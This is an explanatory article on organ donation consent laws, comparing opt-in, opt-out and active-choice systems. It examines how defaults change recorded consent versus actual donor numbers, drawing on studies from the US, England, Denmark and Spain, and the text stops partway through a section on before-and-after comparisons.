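# Default effects on organ donation and what they reveal about genuine endorsement

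## What does it mean to be an organ donor by default?

In deceased organ donation, organs are removed from a person who has died and transplanted into patients whose own organs are failing. One donor can supply kidneys, liver, lungs, heart, pancreas and intestine, and most organs for transplant have no other source. There are never enough organs. *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation* (Kessler and Roth, 2025) puts the United States waiting list at over 100,000 people, with more than 10,000 dying each year while on it.

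Any country with a transplant service needs a rule about whose organs surgeons may take. The rule is easy to apply to people who have recorded a clear yes or no, so most of the difficulty concerns adults who have recorded nothing. The default is how the rule treats these adults. Some laws treat them as non-donors until someone says otherwise, while others treat them as willing donors, even though they have filled in no form and may never have heard of the rule.

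Researchers have argued especially intensely about these laws since 2003, when Johnson and Goldstein's *Do Defaults Save Lives?* reported consent rates of at most 27.5% in European countries where people had to sign up and at least 85.9% where they had to object. Those percentages describe people's recorded donor status, which is easy to confuse with how many transplants result.

### The consent systems

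Under an opt-in rule, also called explicit consent, people join the donor register only if they sign up. The United States uses this rule. Kessler and Roth explain that US gift law requires an affirmative statement before a state can add anyone to a registry, and people typically make that statement at the motor vehicle office. If an American dies without having signed up, the next of kin can still donate the organs, so not registering does not amount to refusing.

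England adopted an opt-out rule in May 2020, so adults there count as willing donors unless they have recorded a decision not to donate or belong to an excluded group. The NHS's *Organ donation laws* uses the term "deemed consent" for the law in England and Wales and "deemed authorisation" for Scotland's, while academics often write "presumed consent". People in England can still sign up as donors, so the register holds explicit decisions both for and against donation, and the default applies to everyone else.

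England's opt-out is soft, meaning that staff ask the family, who can in practice override deemed consent and even a signed registration. According to McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, however, the law took the decision away from relatives and required them to support whatever the dead person had decided.

A strict opt-out gives the family little or no power to refuse. Singapore has such a law, the Human Organ Transplant Act, which covers citizens and permanent residents aged 21 and over, except those with a mental disorder, and applies to the kidneys, liver, heart and corneas. According to Live On's *Frequently asked questions about organ donation in Singapore*, only the individual can opt out, and the Act does not require the next of kin's consent. People who opt out get lower priority if they later need a transplant.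 It is harder to establish how strictly the law is applied. In *Updating Organ Donation Scheme by Strengthening Legislation* (2025), Singapore's Ministry of Health told parliament that when relatives object strongly, healthcare teams speak with them to address their concerns, but it did not say what happens if the relatives still object. In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, a comparison of countries between 2000 and 2023, every country that moved from opt-in to opt-out began with a soft rule.

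Active choice, or mandated choice, tries to avoid a default by requiring each person to answer. New Zealand puts the question on the driving licence form, and *Organ and tissue donation*, guidance from the transport agency NZTA, says applicants must tick "yes" or "no" to get a licence card. Ticking "yes" puts the word "DONOR" on the card and in the licence database, but staff will still ask the family. Community Law's *Consent to organ donation* says that choosing not to have "Donor" on a licence does not count as an informed objection in law, so relatives can validly agree to donation by someone who ticked "no".

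Real systems mix these types. In the United States, 41 of the 50 jurisdictions whose forms Kessler and Roth examined ask a yes/no question, although the law remains opt-in. New York requires applicants to complete the donor section but offers them "yes" or "skip this question", and under the statute reproduced in Justia's *2019 New York Laws* (2019), the state keeps no record of those who skip. The Netherlands went furthest, asking every adult from July 2020 to register a yes, a no or a delegation to someone else, and entering those who did not reply as "No objection". *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026, 34% had registered a yes, 31% a no and 11% a delegation, while the remaining 24% were listed as "No objection".

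### From a record to a transplant

Being on a donor register matters only if the registered person dies in a particular way. Donors most often die after a stroke, a heart attack or a severe head injury. UNOS's *Deceased donation*, a guide from the nonprofit that serves the American transplant system, describes what happens to such a patient in the hospital. Emergency staff try to save the patient's life, with a ventilator if necessary. In intensive care, a doctor tests for damage to the brain and organs. If the brain has permanently stopped working, doctors declare death, and the ventilator continues to support the body. Someone who dies at home normally can't donate organs, because they deteriorate quickly without that support.

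Staff from an organ procurement organisation, the body that arranges donation, then assess whether the organs are medically suitable. They check the register and talk with the family. If the patient had signed up, staff tell the family; otherwise, in the United States, the family decides whether to donate. Surgeons remove the organs only after a computer search for matching recipients, and then send them to the recipients' hospitals.

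Donation can also follow circulatory death, when the heart has stopped, but the steps come in a different order. According to AOPO (2026), the American association of procurement organisations, the family first discusses with the medical team whether to end life support. Once they agree to end it, the procurement staff explain donation and confirm authorisation. The hospital team then withdraws the ventilator while the surgeons stand by. This route now accounts for a large share of donors. *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Israni, Zaun and colleagues, classifies 9,705 of the 16,989 Americans who became deceased donors in 2024 as brain-death donors and the rest as circulatory-death donors.

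Very few deaths allow organ donation. Kessler and Roth cite estimates that 35,000 to 40,000 people a year die in the United States in ways that would allow transplantation, about 1.5% of all deaths and 5% of deaths in hospital. Over the same period the country averaged 7,228 donors a year, roughly one for every five such deaths. AOPO's *How the Organ Donation Process Works* (2021) gives figures for each stage of the process in 2020. Of some 2.8 million deaths, about 715,000 occurred in hospital and about 150,000 on a ventilator. After medical evaluation and family authorisation, between 15,000 and 17,000 remained, and 12,588 people became donors.

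The average of 7,228 comes from an earlier decade. The United States had 8,268 donors in 2013 and roughly twice as many by 2024. The total then fell 2.5% to 16,550 in 2025, which UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) calls the first decline in more than a decade. During those years, hospitals made more use of circulatory-death donors and donors over 65, while the law stayed opt-in.

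For about 98 people in every 100, the register entry is never used. For the others it seems to matter a good deal. Kessler and Roth report that in New England from 2010 to 2012, organs were recovered from medically suitable patients 32 to 44 percentage points more often when the patient had registered. Part of that gap may arise because the families of people who register are probably more willing to agree anyway.

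### Four measures that sound alike

Writers use "consent rate" and "donation rate" to mean several different things. The table lists four of them, with recent values for England taken from Jansen and colleagues or calculated from their counts.

| Measure | Definition | England |
|---|---|---|
| Effective consent rate | Share of a population that the rule treats as consenting: those who signed up under opt-in, those who did not object under opt-out | About 96% (January 2026) |
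| Family consent rate | Share of approached families that agree to donation | 57% (2025) |
| Overall consent rate | Share of all potential donors for whom staff obtain consent, with registered refusals counting as refusals | About 36% (2022–2025) |
| Deceased donor rate | Deceased donors per million population in a year | About 21 (2025) |

The 96% is all residents except the 4% who have opted out. It is slightly too high because it includes children and the excluded groups. Only 40% of residents have signed up. The other 56% or so have done nothing and are donors by default under the law.

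Most of the drop from 57% to 36% seems to come from patients whose families nobody approached. Around a third of eligible donors in England fail a medical screening before staff would approach the family, and they appear to stay in the denominator of the overall rate. Registered refusals seem to explain little of the drop, since only about 3% of potential donors in England whose registration status was known had registered one.

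In the Netherlands, some 39% of potential donors in 2025 had registered a refusal, and staff now don't approach many of their families because the answer is already known. The Dutch family consent rate of 56% therefore leaves out many refusals. If a law leads people to register refusals that their families would otherwise have given at the bedside, the family consent rate can rise without any increase in donors, so comparisons between countries, or before and after a change in the law, also need the overall consent rate.

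The deceased donor rate can change even when consent does not, because it also depends on how many people die on ventilators, how many intensive care beds and specialist staff a country has, and which organs its surgeons will accept. It is also easy to confuse with the "donation rate", which *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019) defines as the proportion of eligible donors from whom surgeons remove organs.

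### What a "yes" might mean

All four measures count yeses without distinguishing between different kinds of yes. A person counted as a yes may simply not have objected, or they may have permitted donation, want it to happen, or think it is right. People often hold several of these attitudes at once, but any one of them can occur without the others.

Not objecting requires the least of a person, who need not know the rule or have thought about it. Some systems need nothing more. The National Academies' *Organ Donation* (2006) distinguishes presumed consent from "routine removal", which rests on society's authority over dead bodies. Routine removal may let people opt out, but it does not depend on the public understanding the policy or participating voluntarily. Presumed consent rests on the stronger claim that silence can stand in for the individual's own agreement.

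To permit donation, a person has to know there is a question and actively agree, as an American does by joining a state registry. They can do so without caring whether they become a donor, just as plenty of people would let a neighbour borrow a ladder without caring whether he does.

People can want to donate their organs without having recorded their permission. In the American survey that Kessler and Roth quote, 90.4% of people supported organ donation and 49.9% had registered. Under an opt-out rule, silence counts as permission, and it can match a preference that the person has never expressed. *Governance quality indicators for organ procurement policies* reports medium to low public awareness of the opt-out rule in Spain, Greece and Slovenia, but a high proportion of unexpressed preferences that agree with the rule. Spaniards who have not stated a preference may well want to donate,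 but finding out requires a survey.

The judgment that donation is right is a moral one, and it applies to other people as well as oneself. Someone can think donation admirable and still recoil from surgeons opening her own chest, while someone else may sign up because his brother received a kidney, with no opinion about what other people ought to do. The 90.4% figure is also ambiguous here, since "support" for organ donation could mean a moral view, a personal wish or general goodwill towards hospitals.

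A missing yes is just as hard to interpret, and people take into account how the question was asked. Kessler and Roth asked 803 online participants whether relatives should donate a dead person's organs. When the deceased had left an opt-in box blank, 38.1% said they should, compared with 26.7% when the deceased had chosen "no" on a yes/no question. The participants evidently did not take a blank box for a refusal, though the cases were hypothetical and Kessler and Roth advise some scepticism about hypothetical answers in this field.

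These distinctions matter to anyone who infers people's values from their choices, such as a health minister quoting the register or an AI system built to learn what people care about. In January 2020, 35% of people in England had signed up as donors. Four months later, the law began treating nearly everyone as willing. An observer who took the effective consent rate as a measure of approval would have to conclude that more than half the country had changed its mind in a day. People may not even have had a settled view beforehand. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, argue that people construct their decisions about donation when they are asked, so the form of the question helps shape the answer.

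## How much does the default change who is recorded as consenting?

Johnson and Goldstein claim that people construct a decision about donation when asked, and they base this partly on a small online experiment. They asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors, using three versions of the question. Some participants imagined that they had just moved to a state where nobody is a donor without signing up, and others imagined a state where everyone is a donor unless they object. Both groups could keep or change their starting status. The rest had to choose with no starting status.

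Under opt-in, 42% consented, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default. Changing status took one mouse click, so the trouble of filling in forms can't explain much of the difference.

Opt-out produced almost the same consent rate as the 79% found by asking people outright, while opt-in produced a much lower one. Johnson and Goldstein therefore used 79% as an estimate of how many people want to be donors. They noted that opt-in leaves some willing people unrecorded, so patients lose organs they might have received, while opt-out records some unwilling people as donors, which could lead to indignation and bad publicity. By subtraction, of every 100 people, opt-in misses 37 who are willing and opt-out wrongly includes about three who are not.

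These results come from only 161 people. Kessler and Roth, who got the group sizes from Johnson and Goldstein, report 54 people in the opt-in group and 46 in the group with no default, which leaves 61 for opt-out. With groups this small, the true gap between opt-in and opt-out, measured at 40 points, could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 56 points, though it is very unlikely to be zero. The three-point gap between opt-out and no default is much less certain, since the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of ten points or more.

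The participants were also answering a question about an imaginary move to an imaginary state, and nobody's donor status changed. Even when the choice is real, some people don't answer yes or no. Johnson and Goldstein report that when Virginia required people to choose, more than 24% refused to report a preference.

### What the country figures count

The country comparison became much better known than the experiment. Johnson and Goldstein calculated effective consent rates for eleven European countries, using figures from an earlier survey of donor registers and contacting several central registries to fill the gaps. The four opt-in countries were Denmark at 4.25%, Germany at 12%, the United Kingdom at 17.17% and the Netherlands at 27.5%. The seven opt-out countries were Sweden at 85.9%, Belgium at 98%, and Poland, Portugal, France, Hungary and Austria, which all exceeded 99%, with Austria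 highest at 99.98%. The lowest opt-out rate was nearly 60 percentage points above the highest opt-in rate.

The effective consent rate counts only people who sign up under an opt-in rule, but under opt-out it counts everyone who does not object, so some of the gap follows from the definition. Suppose that a share *a* of adults would take the trouble to record a yes, a share *b* would do so to record a no, and the rest would do nothing under either rule. The effective consent rate is then *a* under opt-in and 1 − *b* under opt-out. The difference, 1 − *a* − *b*, is the share of people who do nothing.

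The consent rate on England's register is 40% counting only people who have opted in, and 96% counting everyone who has not opted out. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) evidently sees a difference between the two, since it is still asking a million more people across the United Kingdom to sign up by the end of the year.

Johnson and Goldstein used the gap between countries to argue against the idea that people simply have fixed preferences about donation and act on them. If nearly everyone did, hardly anyone would leave their choice unrecorded, and the rates under the two rules would be close together. The figures show that most people in both groups of countries recorded nothing, but they don't show whether those people had a preference they never got round to recording or had no preference.

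Objection rates also varied widely among the opt-out countries. About 14% of Swedes had objected, compared with one Austrian in 5,000. The two countries probably differed in how easy it was to object and how many people knew they could, since it is hard to believe that Swedes were 700 times as hostile to donation.

Johnson and Goldstein thought the gap was wider between countries than in their experiment because changing status in real life meant filling out forms, making phone calls or sending mail. That is probably part of the reason. But everyone in the experiment had at least read the question, whereas an Austrian could remain a presumed donor for life without ever seeing one. Unlike the experiment, which measured how a default affects people's answers, the country figures mostly measure what happens when people don't answer.

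Popular accounts tend to miss this distinction. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, quotes the behavioural economist Dan Ariely describing the chart as the percentage of people "who are willing to donate their organs after they pass away". Ariely attributed the gap to the design of a form at the motor vehicle office, with a box that people in both kinds of country leave unticked. Collins points out that the opt-out figures did not come from such a form. Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us*, a summary written for designers, reports the answers in the online experiment as donations, saying that 42% and 82% of participants "donated".

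Specialists make this mistake too. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), which Johnson co-wrote, describes the country figures as a difference in "organ donation signup", although people in an opt-out country become presumed donors by not signing anything.

*Nudge*, by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, said that a switch in the default "would have a major impact", as quoted in *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021). In a later book, *Misbehaving*, quoted by Collins, Thaler recalls that the chart had first seemed to support a simple policy of switching to presumed consent. He and Sunstein gave that up after learning that hospital staff in most of these countries still ask the family. Thaler adds that failing to fill out an opt-out form is not a strong indication of what someone believed. He and Sunstein came to prefer active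 choice, and Thaler pointed to Alaska and Montana, where asking people as they renewed a driving licence had brought rates above 80%.

### A test with real registrations

American policymakers did much the same. US law rules out an opt-out register but allows a yes/no question, and the 2003 experiment suggested that consent would rise from 42% to 79% in states that adopted one. Kessler and Roth tested whether this happens when the registration is real.

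Kessler and Roth studied 1,043 Massachusetts residents. Of these, 514 came to a Harvard laboratory between 2010 and 2016, without knowing in advance that the study was about organ donation, and 529 took part online in 2016. The software was connected to the state's donor registry, so Kessler and Roth could see each person's current status, and any change took effect immediately. Roughly half the participants saw an opt-in box that they could tick or leave blank. The others had to pick one of two buttons to continue. For someone not yet registered, the buttons meant joining the registry or staying off it.

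The yes/no question did not increase registrations. Among the 377 people who were unregistered at the start, the registration rate was two to four percentage points lower with the yes/no question than with the opt-in box, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table compares the share of people who were donors at the end of each study.

| Study | Opt-in | Yes/no, no default | Opt-out |
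|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Goldstein, hypothetical | 42% | 79% | 82% |
| Kessler and Roth, in person | 60% | 60% | Not tested |
| Kessler and Roth, all participants | 73% | 73% | Not tested |

Kessler and Roth compared active choice only with opt-in, so their result does not show that an opt-out default would fail to change the record. It does contradict the 37-point gap that the 2003 experiment found between an opt-in box and a plain question, the finding states had acted on.

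The study was large enough to detect an improvement of 37 percentage points, but it could have missed one of 5. With all participants included, Kessler and Roth calculate that they had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. But two-thirds of those people were already registered and almost none of them left, so the question could make little difference to them. Among the unregistered, the detectable difference was about 14 points.

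Kessler and Roth attribute the contrast with the earlier result to their use of real rather than hypothetical decisions. That may well be right, but the participants' situations also differed. Johnson and Goldstein's participants imagined having just moved to a new state. Everyone in the Massachusetts study held a state licence, permit or identity card, so those who were unregistered had already passed up at least one chance to register. A yes/no question might raise registration more among people who are considering donation for the first time.

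### Three states that changed the question

Evidence from motor vehicle offices covers far more people and includes first-time applicants. Kessler and Roth asked every state for its registration figures from 2010 to 2016, and filed freedom of information requests where officials did not reply. Three states had changed the form of the question and had usable data from before and after. California moved from an opt-in box to yes/no in July 2011, a change that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger credited to lobbying by Steve Jobs. New York switched to its "yes" or "skip this question" form in October 2013. Hawaii switched from yes/no to an opt-in box in September 2014.

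Kessler and Roth compared the change in each state's registration rate with the change over the same period in states that had not changed the question. Depending on the statistical controls, California's rate was between 1.9 and 5.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The estimates for New York ranged from 1.6 points lower to 0.1 higher. Hawaii's rate fell by 1.7 to 3 points after the state abandoned yes/no, which on its own would suggest that the yes/no question raises registration. Pooling all three states gives an effect of −0.1 percentage points for yes/no, with a margin of error of a little over two points.

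This method assumes that the states' rates would have moved in parallel if no state had changed its form. New York and Hawaii may already have been drifting away from the others before the change, and the data for California are too limited to rule out a similar drift there. Kessler and Roth constructed the comparison group differently and got similar estimates. A small effect in either direction remains possible. The high rates in Alaska and Montana may reflect who lives there as much as how the office asks, so a comparison within the same state over time is a better guide to the effect of the question.

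### What happens when people are asked again

The largest change in the Massachusetts study came from simply asking people about registration. Of the 377 unregistered participants, 102 (27%) joined the registry. Six of the 666 who were already registered (under 1%) left, for a net gain of 96 donors.

The people who joined had all passed up an earlier chance to register, so their absence from the registry had not been a settled refusal. Some may have been in a hurry at the motor vehicle office or put off by the subject, and others may have changed their minds since. People already on the registry were much less likely to change their status. Kessler and Roth infer from this that a name on an American registry is a reliable sign that the person still intends to donate.

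The remaining 275 stayed off the registry, even though they were asked directly and could join with a single click. In the laboratory sample, the share registered rose from 46% to 60%, well below the 79% in the hypothetical experiment and the 90% who tell survey researchers that they support donation. An opt-in record seems to omit many willing people, but it would be a mistake to assume that everyone missing from it is willing and just hasn't signed up.

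Even the 27% may be too high because of experimenter demand, the tendency of participants to do what they think the researchers want. Few participants would guess that researchers studying donor registration wanted fewer donors. Kessler and Roth tried to keep the wording neutral and gave registered donors an equal chance to leave the registry. They also found that people joined at almost the same rate online, where no experimenter was present, as in the laboratory. That is only partly reassuring, because the online participants learned the topic before they began, and people who disliked it may have dropped out. Registered donors made up 81% of the online group, a higher proportion than in the state as a whole.

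Demand effects are a weaker objection to the finding about question wording, because they should push people towards registering in both groups. They could still have narrowed the difference a little. Participants paid $15 to sit at a screen will probably read an opt-in box that they would have skipped at the motor vehicle office, and much of the case for a yes/no question was that it stops people skipping. The state data don't have this problem, and they also show an effect close to zero.

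People might also tick an opt-in box out of habit, which would inflate apparent consent in the opt-in group. Kessler and Roth checked this by asking some participants whether they were 100 years old. Two of the 308 who saw an opt-in box ticked it, and none of the 314 who saw a yes/no question said yes, so careless ticking was rare.

What people knew about donation may have mattered more than the form of the question. In the earliest sessions, participants who saw a list of the organs a donor can give were about 12 percentage points more likely to register than those who didn't, though this estimate is imprecise and barely distinguishable from chance. They also thought a single donor could save more lives (12.6 on average, against 9.6), which suggests how the list might have worked.

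### Default effects elsewhere

Researchers have tested defaults on pensions, insurance, energy contracts and many other choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies of yes-or-no choices, the opt-out version raised uptake by about 27 percentage points.

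That is a large effect, though smaller than the 40 points in the 2003 experiment, and the results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were indistinguishable from zero and two were clearly negative, meaning that fewer people took an option when it was the default. About 98% of the variation came from something other than sampling error. Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger effects in consumer choices and weaker ones in environmental choices. *The Nudging Effect of Default Options* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021), another meta-analysis, found that defaults worked better for money matters than for health, and better in Western cultures than in Eastern ones. These differences are reasons not to apply an average drawn partly from pensions and shopping to organ donation.

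The time people take to decide also matters. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had a larger advantage when people decided quickly and a trivial advantage or none when they took longer. If that holds for organ donation, a default should influence hurried answers more than considered ones.

The average of published results may also be too high, because journals are more likely to print a striking effect than a null result. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of this bias when they tested for it. One of their tests suggested that some large effects were missing, and adding estimates for them raised the average to 0.80. They advise caution, because such tests work poorly when results vary as much as these do.

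Researchers have argued much more fiercely over nudges in general, a category that includes defaults and many other ways of arranging a choice. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and estimated 0.04. Szászi and colleagues, who included Daniel Goldstein of the 2003 experiment, got 0.01. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, also judged the original average too high. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, described a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. It found a small positive effect that was indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias.

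Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that averaging such different studies produces a meaningless number. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrections assume true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Because 91% of the estimates in the data from 2022 were positive, the corrections infer that many negative results went unpublished. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing and a few did a lot. Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive results after its own correction, though an average that excludes negative results could hardly have come out at zero.

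Defaults may well be among the nudges with large effects, but these analyses do not show how large those effects are. Kessler and Roth cite a suggestive comparison by DellaVigna and Linos. Nudges in academic journals raised the target behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, while those run by two large American nudge units raised it by 1.4. The gap between the hypothetical and real donor studies fits that pattern, although the nudge units' work covered far more than defaults.

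### Denmark's new register

Denmark had the lowest rate on the 2003 chart, at 4.25%. By early 2023, with the opt-in rule still in place, about 1.3 million people, or 27% of Danes over 15, were on the register, according to CPH Post's *Government finally warming up to opt-out organ donations* (2023). Some of them had presumably registered a refusal. Registration can evidently rise substantially without a change in the default.

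The Danish parliament then voted for what it called a soft opt-out model, in force since 1 June 2025. Folketinget's *Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven* (2024) automatically places every resident aged 18 or over on the organ donor register. Under the same act, surgeons may remove organs from someone who never stated a wish only if the next of kin consent, and they may not remove any if there is no next of kin.

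That was already the law, and the explanatory notes in Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven* (2024), the health ministry's bill, set out the old provision on next of kin in nearly the same words. The ministry explained that automatic listing does not make anybody a donor and that people must confirm their position. Its letter to citizens, *Det er vigtigt, at du tager stilling til organdonation*, calls the new starting status "full permission – not confirmed". Denmark has changed what the register displays for someone who has not stated a position, but donation still requires a yes from that person or the family.

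Despite its title, Denmark's law is closer to opt-in than to England's deemed consent by the definitions used here. At the end of September 2026, 1,941,790 people had registered a position, just under four in ten of those over 15, according to B.T.'s *Næsten to millioner borgere har taget stilling til organdonation* (2026). Of those who registered, 66% had given full permission, 16% had given partial permission and 14% had refused. So roughly a third of Danes over 15 have actively agreed to donate at least some organs. Counting everyone who has not refused, as the 2003 chart did for opt-out countries, would give about 95%.

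The number of people with a registered position has grown by 38% from 1,404,297 two years earlier. Helle Haubro Andersen, who heads the Danish Centre for Organ Donation, told B.T. that many more people typically take a position when contacted directly. The new rules came with a message to citizens' digital mailboxes. This fits the Massachusetts result, where asking again led more than a quarter of the unregistered to register. But when the Netherlands sent out more than 12 million letters while setting up its national register, Johnson and Goldstein report that the effective consent rate did not change.

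The new starting status may have helped in Denmark too, because a willing person now only has to confirm an entry that already reads "full permission". But every adult got the new status and the letters together, so their effects can't be separated. It is also unclear how many of the new registrations would have come in anyway.

The number of transplant recipients also rose, from 338 in 2022 to 455 in 2025, but it had already reached 433 in 2024, before the new register existed. Danish hospitals began accepting donations after circulatory death in 2023, and B.T.'s *Ny metode har givet flere organdonorer end forventet* (2026) reports 100 such donors since then.

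## Does an opt-out law lead to more donors?

In the 2003 chart, recorded consent was on average more than six times as high in opt-out countries as in opt-in countries, but the difference in actual donors is far smaller. Johnson and Goldstein compared deceased donor rates in 17 European countries between 1991 and 2001, allowing for differences in transplant infrastructure, education and religion. They estimated 14.1 donors per million people under opt-in and 16.4 under opt-out, an increase of 16.3%.

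They compared this with a study by Gimbel and colleagues, which covered more countries, including many in Eastern Europe. In that study, the 1999 rate was 10.8 donors per million under opt-in and 16.9 under opt-out, an increase of 56.5%. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Gimbel and colleagues, according to Steffel and colleagues, classified countries by hospital practice rather than by law. A country whose doctors ignored its opt-out law would presumably have counted as opt-in.

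### Comparing countries

*The Impact of Presumed Consent Legislation on Cadaveric Organ Donation* (Abadie and Gay, 2004) covers 22 Western countries from 1993 to 2002. The opt-out countries averaged 17.3 donors per million people, and the opt-in countries averaged 14.2. With so few countries, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Abadie and Gay's estimate grew when they adjusted for national income or health spending, with donor rates about 26% higher under opt-out. The figure stayed between roughly 25% and 30% when they also adjusted for religion, legal tradition, and deaths from road accidents and strokes. It remained large when they left out Spain, which has an opt-out law and had the highest donor rate. Adjustment raised the estimate because the opt-out countries were on average poorer and spent less on health, so their donor rates were higher than expected for their income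 and health spending.

In most of these countries families made the final decision whatever the law said, but Abadie and Gay offer a model of how the law could still have mattered. Suppose each person attaches some value *v* to being a donor, positive for those who want it and negative for those who don't. The family observes this value only with random error *ε*, as *z* = *v* + *ε*. Recording a decision carries a small burden *c*, mainly the unpleasantness of thinking about one's own death. Under opt-in, some keen people sign up, so a family whose relative did not sign up can infer that he was probably less keen. Under opt-out, some of the people most opposed have objected, so the lack of a recorded decision suggests more willingness than it does under opt-in.

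In a worked example, Abadie and Gay let *v* and *ε* follow standard bell curves and set *c* at 0.25. About 18% of people record a decision under either law, but donation goes ahead in 44% of cases under opt-in and 56% under opt-out. A law that nobody enforces could therefore produce more donors, provided families reason in this way. Abadie and Gay add that the same model predicts no effect or a negative one under other assumptions.

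Arshad, Anderson and Sharif (2019), in *Comparison of organ donation and transplantation rates between opt-out and opt-in systems*, used later data from a wider set of countries: 2016 figures for 35 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. There were 20.3 deceased donors per million people under opt-out and 15.4 under opt-in, a gap of about a third, as large as the one Abadie and Gay reported. The difference was not statistically significant, because donor rates vary so much from country to country that even a gap this wide could be due to chance. News reports and policy papers tend to quote results like this as showing no difference. Arshad and colleagues also found no association between the law and deceased donor numbers after adjusting for other characteristics of the countries.

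The bigger difficulty is confounding, which occurs when something else influences both a country's law and its number of donors. The 26 countries in Felder and Abbasi's *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (2025) illustrate the problem. Ten of the 16 with opt-out laws have a Catholic majority, compared with two of the ten with opt-in laws, and all five common-law countries use opt-in. The paper's regression associates opt-out with about 9 extra transplants from deceased donors per million people, and a Catholic majority with about 11. Opt-out laws and Catholic majorities overlap so much that a sample of 26 is too small to separate their effects reliably.

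Abadie and Gay also worried that countries whose people favour donation might be more likely to pass opt-out laws. Comparing each country before and after a change in the law would address this, but only Sweden had switched during the ten years they studied, so they used blood donation as a rough measure of public generosity. People in opt-out countries gave no more blood than people elsewhere, and if anything gave less, so generosity probably doesn't explain the gap in organ donation. But blood donation is a poor guide to how well a country's hospitals find potential organ donors, and Spain's record suggests that this matters a great deal.

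### Spain

Spain introduced an opt-out law in 1979 and today has the highest donor rate in the world, so advocates of opt-out often cite it. But as Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) point out in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, donor numbers only began to rise ten years after the law, when Spain had built a network of transplant coordinators and trained hospital staff.

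Abadie and Gay describe three parts of this "Spanish model". Coordination teams that are independent of the transplant surgeons approach the families, so the surgeons and the patient's doctors don't have to. The state reimburses hospitals for the cost of obtaining organs. A network of national, regional and hospital offices manages the process. The coordinators do not go ahead without the family's approval, even though the law would let them.

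Rees, Mclaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*, compared Spain's documents and procedures with England's. Spanish doctors can admit a dying patient to intensive care solely to keep donation possible, and they tell the family this beforehand. Emergency staff consider donation early enough for it to influence which hospital a patient goes to. England has too few intensive care beds to admit patients solely for donation, and hospital staff other than the specialist nurses are discouraged from raising the subject with families. Spain has no organ donor register, so people who want to record a decision get a form from a family doctor, sign it before a witness and have it added to their health record.

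In 2022, Spain had 46.7 deceased donors per million people and England had 20.1, although both countries had opt-out laws. Spain also had a higher consent rate, 84% compared with 65% in England. If England had matched Spain's consent rate and nothing else had changed, it would have had about 26 donors per million, closing less than a quarter of the gap. This calculation is crude because the two countries may not count potential donors in the same way, but it suggests that most of Spain's lead comes from finding more potential donors and keeping donation possible, rather than from persuading more families.

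Researchers disagree about how to classify Spain. Rees and colleagues call its law a "hard" opt-out, although they also report that a family member must sign the donation form. Arshad and colleagues counted Spain as opt-in for their main results, apparently because of how its system works in practice. When Sharif moves Spain to the opt-out group in *Opt-out and living kidney donation*, a set of conference slides, the gap in deceased donors widens to 20.6 per million under opt-out against 14.7 under opt-in, and the probability of seeing so large a gap by chance falls from about 20% to 6%. Kidney transplants from deceased donors, which had not differed significantly before, become significantly more common under opt-out. Because the results depend so much on how one country is classified, they are weak evidence in either direction.

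An increase in recorded consent does not always lead to more donations. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig told the German parliament that the share of Germans carrying a donor card rose from 22% in 2012 to 40% in 2022, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates but can create uncertainty*. The donation rate fell over the same period.

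### Before and after a change in the law

Comparing donations in the same country before and after a change in the law rules out fixed differences between countries, such as religion and legal tradition. Steffel and colleagues list several studies of this kind, some of which found large increases. Kidney donations in Belgium rose by 86% to 106% within about three years of the 1986 opt-out law. Donations at one Austrian transplant centre more than doubled after 1982, and kidney donations in Singapore rose by 565% after its 1987 law.

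But transplantation was growing quickly everywhere. The Austrian and Singaporean studies compared the years after each law with averages going back to 1965 and 1970 respectively, when surgeons could do far fewer transplants. Neither study adjusted for the trend. In Chile, by contrast, donor rates were 29% lower in the two years after its law took effect in 2010 than in the decade before.

More recent comparisons have the same weakness. Saggi, Akbar and Choi (2019) studied six countries that switched and found that liver donation rose in all of them and kidney donation in four. Matesanz and Domínguez-Gil wrote in *Opt-out legislations* (2019) that there were no clear examples of a real, sustained increase after a change in the law. Iceland might now be one. McLaughlin and Mays report that it moved from the middle or lower part of the world rankings to near the top within about four years of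 switching. But they also point out that governments usually introduce opt-out alongside other reforms. Iceland also has fewer than 400,000 people, so one extra donor raises its annual rate by more than two per million.

Dallacker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the law from the trend. They used yearly counts of deceased donors in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The counts start between 1988 and 2000, depending on the country, and end in 2022.

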